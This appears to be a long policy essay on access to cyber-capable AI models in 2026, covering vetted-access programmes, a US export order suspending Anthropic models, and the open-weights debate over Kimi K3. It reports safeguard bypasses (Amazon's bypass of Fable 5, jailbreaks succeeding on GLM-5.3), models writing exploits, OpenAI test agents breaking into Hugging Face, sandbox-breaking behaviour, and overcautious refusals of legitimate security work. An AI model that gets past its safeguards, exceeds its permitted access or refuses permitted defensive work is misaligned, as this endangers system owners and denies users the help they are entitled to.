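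*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the launch as partly a publicity stunt and compares it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Anthropic did gain attention from calling its model dangerous, but it had stronger evidence than OpenAI did. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 mostly because of what people might do with it, whereas a government institute had tested Mythos Preview and watched it take over a network.

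On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access. The new organisations had lost eight weeks of a buffer that might last only six months. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations in total, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities.

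### Giving out the results

Willison, who was not a partner, called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. This seems right for the first weeks, because the early partners maintain software that billions of people use, and their repairs also protect people who don't have access to the model. The same argument is weaker as a defence of Anthropic's choice of partners. Anthropic could have published its criteria or let an outside body apply them, and in April it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work.

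Anthropic released a public version sooner than it had led people to expect. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which had the abilities of the new Mythos 5 but passed many requests about hacking and biology to an older model. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards would also block some legitimate security work. Blocking broadly is much easier than telling a defender from an attacker, which may explain how Anthropic had safeguards ready so quickly. Except during a suspension that the American government ordered in June, the public could then use the model for almost everything but the kinds of work that had led Anthropic to restrict access.

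In August Anthropic found a way to share more of that work without sharing the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They could not instruct the model themselves, so they could not ask it for an exploit. An attacker with somebody else's code might still learn from the list, but for a small company the service is much better than waiting for an invitation. It is less useful to researchers whose questions go beyond what the scan covers.

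### OpenAI withholds a function

OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 when Fable 5 appeared. In August it split its programme, Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier, and offered approved users a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

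In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, based on its own tests. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits without human help. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally, but gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users later.

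Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from everyone outside the programme, including people who might have wanted it for chemistry or accounting. OpenAI withheld a function, which deprived the public of much less. But that restriction works only if the safeguards recognise attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past Astra's refusals. Separate filters and account monitoring therefore have to catch many of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

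On 3 September, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO, ENISA, Ukraine and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland had access to the company's cyber models or tools. The Polish team had used them to help find six flaws in software for internet routers, and the repairs stopped attacks that the team had already observed. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but it illustrates what a country's defenders may miss while they wait for access.

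The same month, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to some customers in the Red tier. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts of the model's work on Linux. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 flaws, all since repaired, while TechCrunch reported that repairs had been prepared for 948 potential issues, at a cost of $1.2 million. Either would be a large improvement on the 75 repairs in the spring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced agents that write repairs and test whether they block an attack. Engineers still have to review each repair, so *D* may shrink more slowly than the demonstrations suggest.

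Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Their case gets stronger as those models improve.

### Applying for access

Anthropic replaced its invitations with an application process on 6 October, six months after the launch. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Individuals who prove their identity can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Anthropic aims to answer them in two days. Only organisations can apply for the middle tier, which allows them to develop exploits and stage authorised attacks. Each organisation can have up to 75 users and must show evidence such as professional certificates. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank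 transfers.

This is fairer than the lobbying in the spring because applicants can read the criteria. But Anthropic still decides who meets them, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The gap between the public and vetted products has also narrowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes two versions of the same underlying model and gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $25 for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early tests showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.2 than in the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate work without preventing any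 attacks.

Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier in collaboration with the US government. A European or Indian company that wants this access to test its own country's power grid therefore needs to satisfy an American company working with American officials.

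## The June 2026 export directive: a government decides who gets access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from letting any foreigner use either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had used export law, which mostly deals with goods, software and technical information leaving the country, to overrule a company's decision about access.

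### Eighteen days

Fable 5 was the public version of the model, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those Anthropic employed. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites Bloomberg's report that the department threatened to prosecute the company.

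Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all of them American.

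Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests that the model needed the department's permission, although President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing.

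When the controls ended, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and compute for government research. It described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions. But when Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on its releases. The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after lifting the controls. On 30 June only a set of American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still consulting officials about the rest, including its foreign partners.

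### What Amazon found

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within a few weeks. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

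Anthropic replied, in effect, that the marginal risk was close to zero. It tested other models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If these results are right, the order prevented almost none of the harm shown in the report, since a foreign attacker could have used a Chinese model that no American licence would cover.

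Anthropic ran those tests itself, with a lot of money at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, and a more persistent attacker might have obtained more. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a bypass that opened up a wide range of hacking tasks would have been far more serious than the same bypass in an older model. Anthropic said nobody had found such a bypass in Fable 5, but it expected somebody eventually would.

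In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the department, as the body that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, but it is still hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban unless officials knew something they have not made public.

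Amazon's finding also cannot explain the ban on Mythos 5, because that model's approved users already had the abilities in question. Semafor reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. This reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company. Such links are a much more ordinary reason for an export control. They would justify cutting off that company, but would hardly justify cutting off a German bank or an engineer in Anthropic's own office.

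### Does using a model export anything?

The legal basis of the order has four steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of certain goods, software and technology. BIS applies it through a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations.
2. Under those rules, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.
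3. If somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. This is a "deemed export". For example, an engineer in San Francisco who gave controlled technology to a German colleague without permanent residence would be exporting it to Germany.
4. The order therefore reaches ordinary users only if letting a person use a model on a server exports or releases something.

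Lutnick cited two more specific powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities provide some factual basis for the second, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

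The fourth step is the most doubtful. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain, for example, working attack code | Most answers are harmless, and filters may block the others |
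| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated cloud services as outside the rules |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model does not by itself release technology, because the user sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown says companies have relied on three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

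The government could answer that users can partly copy a model through distillation. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule covers only source code. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make hosted access one.

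The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Anthropic has often complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distil its models, so distillation may be a much more practical way to copy them than reverse engineering. But the argument would apply to every leading hosted model, and the officials who explained this order talked about hacking.

The government has a better argument for controlling the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably includes an answer that would help someone carry out a cyber attack. If Fable 5 sent attack code to a user in another country, the code would have crossed the border. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models, named no controlled items that their answers would help to build, and could not treat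 answers that did not exist yet as already released. Rozenshtein also doubts that dangerous answers alone would justify a ban on all foreign use. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, takes the government's side more firmly. An export lawyer, she points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology. She thinks the conservative course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument about timing, but it assumes there was an export to stop.

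BIS's own behaviour counts against the broad reading. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS apparently thought it needed the change, and that the bill had still not become law in mid-November. By then BIS had issued a rule on foreign companies' remote use of American chips anyway, and claimed that its existing rules had covered the practice since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That gives the government's reading some support, but less than it might seem, because the chips physically leave the United States while Anthropic's weights stay on its servers.

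The Harvard essay therefore seems to have the better interpretation of the order Lutnick wrote. A narrower order about attack code would have been easier to defend.

No court decided the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers complaining that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

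### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6

On the day that Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations. The government had approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The request to limit the release reportedly followed concerns in the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. TechSpot (2026) relays a report that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

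OpenAI agreed but publicly objected to making government approval of users the "long-term default". In its view, such approval denies the best tools to people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the limited release a short-term step and the best route to wider availability within weeks. By July, anyone could sign up for the model.

This did much less damage than the order to Anthropic, because no customer lost a product they were already using and OpenAI could plan for the delay. But it was harder to challenge. A company that accepts a request has no decision to appeal, and an organisation that the government leaves off the list may never learn why. OpenAI also answered the request two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best products in one evening. For the same reason, HSF Kramer doubts that the programme under the June executive order is really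 voluntary. Kessler did little to dispel that doubt in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

A limit on customers doesn't restrain a model inside the company that built it. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so limiting customers would not have prevented the attack.

### Blocking quickly and reviewing quickly

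There is a serious case for letting a government block a hosted model within hours. If a bypass had given everybody the abilities of Mythos 5, criminals could have collected working attacks in even a few days, and they would still have had them after Anthropic fixed the bypass. Passing a law or writing a regulation takes months. The government can also lift a block later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users lose 1 unit of benefit each day the model is blocked, and that a serious bypass would do 5 units of harm each day the model stays on. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 20%. Officials might have put that chance at 30% on the first evening. If tests over the next three days lowered it to 2%, users would lose 15 units over the remaining 15 days of an 18-day block, which would prevent only 1.5 units of expected harm.

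The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could probably have checked this in a few days. The Commerce Department's spokesman, however, told Semafor that the department had worked diligently "in just two weeks". Although that is fast for export regulation, it is slow for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

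Anthropic also objected to the threshold. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that recalling models over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the government treated every developer that way. Andrew Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, largely agrees. His *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) argues that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so a government that expects this may end up with no useful models. The government would need to consider how serious a bypass is, and not only whether one exists.

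Much of the harm fell on defenders. Approved American users lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, which cut into their short lead over attackers, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for access. Axios reports that allies' cyber capabilities suffered. Barring Anthropic's foreign employees was especially counterproductive because, as Rozenshtein notes, some of them might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

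Anthropic's new filter stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. If the technique exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, users put up with those extra blocks for very little protection.

For companies outside the United States, the more lasting effect is uncertainty. HSF Kramer advises them to plan for suddenly losing American models they depend on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells employers to work out which foreign staff could reach a controlled model, even through other software. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' nationality. That could spare Americans in a future shutdown, but it would also make it much easier for the government to exclude everyone else.

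### Leverage over a company in dispute

Anthropic and the government were already fighting in court when the June order came. Earlier in 2026 the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company tried to stop the military from using its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to get rid of Anthropic "forever".

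The evidence does not establish that the government had a vendetta against Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, which suggests it was singling Anthropic out. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little obvious reason to hurt it, and two weeks later the administration limited OpenAI's release as well.

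If an official can shut down a company's main product by private letter and restore it without published criteria, the company has a strong reason to please that official, even in unrelated disputes. That danger exists whatever anyone's motives are. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic cooperated instead of suing and suggests that this may be the more effective strategy for others. That is probably sound advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, courts may never rule on whether the government has this power.

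Four House members from both parties asked twelve questions about the missing safeguards, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged every model by the same standard, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether it had followed the consultation that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need other departments' approval. That supports the use of a letter, but does not settle whether the department could skip the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

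Anthropic does not oppose the government having the power to restrict access to frontier models. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. After the order, the company repeated that it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later added that the rules should apply equally to every frontier developer.

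Sacks has opposed licensing because he fears that the biggest laboratories would capture the regulator. Anthropic's next step gives some support to that fear. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. The scale considers how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The criteria are sensible, and by Anthropic's account Amazon's finding would score very low on the first. But the companies that would benefit from lenient scores should not have the final say over them.

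A statute could keep most of the directive's speed by letting the government block access for a few days on reasonable suspicion. To extend the block, the government would have to show the company its evidence, obtain an independent test and persuade a judge. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, the Republican Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, who had signed the June letter, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported.

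## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline because Anthropic kept the model on its own servers. It had no such power over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download the model, and some American officials wanted to restrict it.

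### Why K3 caused alarm

K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Investors became less confident that the American lead would last and questioned the billions of dollars going into data centres, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips and improperly distilling American models.

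Besides the sanctions Bessent had raised, officials talked about export controls and a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models on national security grounds to banning them all. But K3 was still far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks, and the complaints about K3 itself mostly concerned chips, copying and competition. Officials in Beijing were uneasy too, and Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that they were considering their own export controls.

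Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which quotes him, replies that free substitutes are little threat if customers still want to pay for the best model, and that if customers switch, the best model was not worth its price to them.

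That answer is good when a rival has built its model independently, but weaker when the rival has used distillation, because a company that copies cheaply can undercut the one that paid for the research, even when customers value the result. The remedy would be a rule against copying, which wouldn't need to mention open weights.

### The letter and its signatories

On 24 July a group of technology companies responded to the talk of bans with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations have signed it, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined later, though the published list does not show the order of signing. Anthropic is not on the list, although eight of the eleven launch partners in its Project Glasswing are.

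Most of the large signatories have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, Google DeepMind develops the open Gemma models, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs AI models. Many signatories would also like to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are under pressure to cut prices because Chinese models are cheaper.

According to the New York Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic lobbied for something narrower than a ban, such as penalties for distillation, which Amodei openly supports.

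The letter and the reply agree on more than the publicity suggested.

| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivals at every level of the industry and lower costs | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their data, adapt a model and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Defence | Defenders need models comparable to those of attackers | Wide access may well help attackers more |
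| Safety of published weights | More people can find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Safeguards are very hard to apply, though new training methods may help |
| Distillation | A legitimate technique, with targeted rules against unlawful uses | Targeted rules against industrial-scale copying |
| Testing | Evaluations, and protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

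### Price and control

Open models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of cyber tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. A ban on Chinese models would therefore affect many ordinary users.

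The June directive had strengthened the argument about control. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Nobody can switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. But most companies can't run a model as large as K3 on their own machines. They would depend on renting computing from a cloud provider instead, though they could switch providers and keep the same model.

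### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Hugging Face's use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in supports the letter's argument. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because Claude Opus and Fable, both closed models, had refused much of the work, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

Three months later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the next version, GLM-5.3, by using it as an attacker might. Fixes to Mozilla's Firefox browser appear in its public code before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings. A victim would have had to click only once. Mozilla could protect users by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but that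 takes work, and attackers can use the model in the meantime.

The two cases support neither side's general claim. An open model helped a company with competent staff that was already under attack. The same family of models could also have helped someone attack Firefox users who were waiting for an update and had no staff to defend them.

### Can many eyes make weights safe?

The signatories compare AI safety with open-source software, where outsiders find flaws that the programmers missed. The comparison works for finding flaws but much less well for fixing them. People who run an open-source web server want fixes and install them, but a criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a better safeguard. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace.

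Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and Fleischer's team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

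Amodei does not claim that safe open weights are impossible, and he mentions modular training research by Anthropic and AE Studio as one promising approach. But the earlier evidence on fine-tuning suggests that any such method would have to withstand tampering by a skilled person with plenty of time, and nobody has yet shown one that does.

### Which tests, and when

The letter's preference for protections against "real and demonstrated harms" is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw after the first harm, but may be too late for a published model, which the developer can't withdraw. Amodei's proposal to test models before release fits open weights better. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and admits that the testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological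 attacks because it would be in danger too.

Amodei's proposal may be harder on open models than it appears. Suppose a test measures whether a model can help design a pathogen once someone has removed its safeguards. A company could still offer the public a closed model that failed, behind filters, but not an open one, so a neutral test might lead to a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei accepts that testing should decide whether open models are riskier. The signatories have reason to worry about who would write the tests, particularly if the companies with the most testing experience also sell closed models.

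Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says they should not be exempt from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right, because most of the benefits the letter cites come from models that would pass any sensible safety test, and the letter gives no reason to leave the others untested.

### Why biology may favour attackers

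Amodei's strongest disagreement with the letter is about biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, and that defending against it would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

The example is slightly less bleak than he suggests. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery. But manufacturers then had to make billions of doses and health workers had to give them, and millions of people died before that work was finished.

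Such delays can be longer than the head start defenders get. If defenders have six months before a dangerous capability appears in an open model, a health service that needs two years to develop, make and distribute a vaccine would finish 18 months too late. Vetted access of the kind Anthropic used for Mythos Preview would then do little good in biology unless defenders could prepare measures that work against many viruses, such as improving ventilation or screening DNA orders.

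Amodei's premise is still uncertain. The 2025 trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, although newer models contain more knowledge and might help trained biologists in ways the trial did not test. Amodei presents the danger as a possibility and wants tests to settle it. In the only relevant comparison of safeguards, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. This is some evidence of how readily the model answers, but very little evidence of whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

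### Exempt from testing

On 4 August the White House told leading American AI companies that its new testing programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. The Straits Times describes the decision as a setback for Amodei. Around the same time, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours.

The exemption had limited practical effect because the programme was voluntary and Moonshot had little reason to send an unreleased model to the American government. Officials can also test an open model without permission once its weights are public, and CAISI has tested several.

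But by then the result cannot affect the release. The government may find a serious danger in a closed model while its developer can still hold it back, but it learns of the same danger in an open model only after copies are on thousands of computers. If the aim was to test models before they could do damage, open models have the greater need for testing before release. The exemption is easier to defend as an admission that the United States cannot make Chinese companies wait.

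### What export controls can still do

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The file itself is a poor chokepoint because an export control assumes that an exporter decides whether to send something abroad. Nobody makes that decision when a customer in Brazil copies K3 from a server in Singapore.

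The Biden administration had already recognised this in January 2025, when it imposed export controls on certain closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, points out. According to an essay in Just Security, controls on American open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users were. They would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security essay argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

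A ban on use by American companies would be even less effective against attackers because, as Amodei notes, people planning cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would prevent almost none of the harm, so it would not satisfy the earlier inequality no matter how dangerous the model was. It could only make sense as trade policy or as a punishment for copying. Brookings expects it to fail at that too, and compares it with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers won customers elsewhere.

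Controls have more effect before a model exists. Training K3's successors takes many advanced chips, and the United States influences who can buy or rent them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it lost access to such chips after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting them out. Companies can also make distillation harder, as Anthropic says it has. These measures also slow Chinese developers' work on closed and harmless models, so they are a blunt way to prevent dangerous releases.

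A law against publishing weights would face another obstacle in the United States, the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the Constitution, but advises lawmakers to include speech protections in any licensing system regardless.

Congress has so far leaned towards promoting open models. In September it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

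### How far behind are open models?

If nobody can stop the release of capable open models, a restriction on a closed model is effective only until an open one catches up. Estimates of that lag range from two to nine months. Researchers usually find the first closed model that scored as high as a given open model, then count the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, showed open models lagging by an average of four months between January and May 2026. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, found lags of roughly two to six months for major open models released since 2024. His results, which run to December 2026, appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary.

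Even for a single model, the answer depends on who measures it and what they test.

| Open model | Measured by | Skills tested | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
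| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | General | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 64 days |

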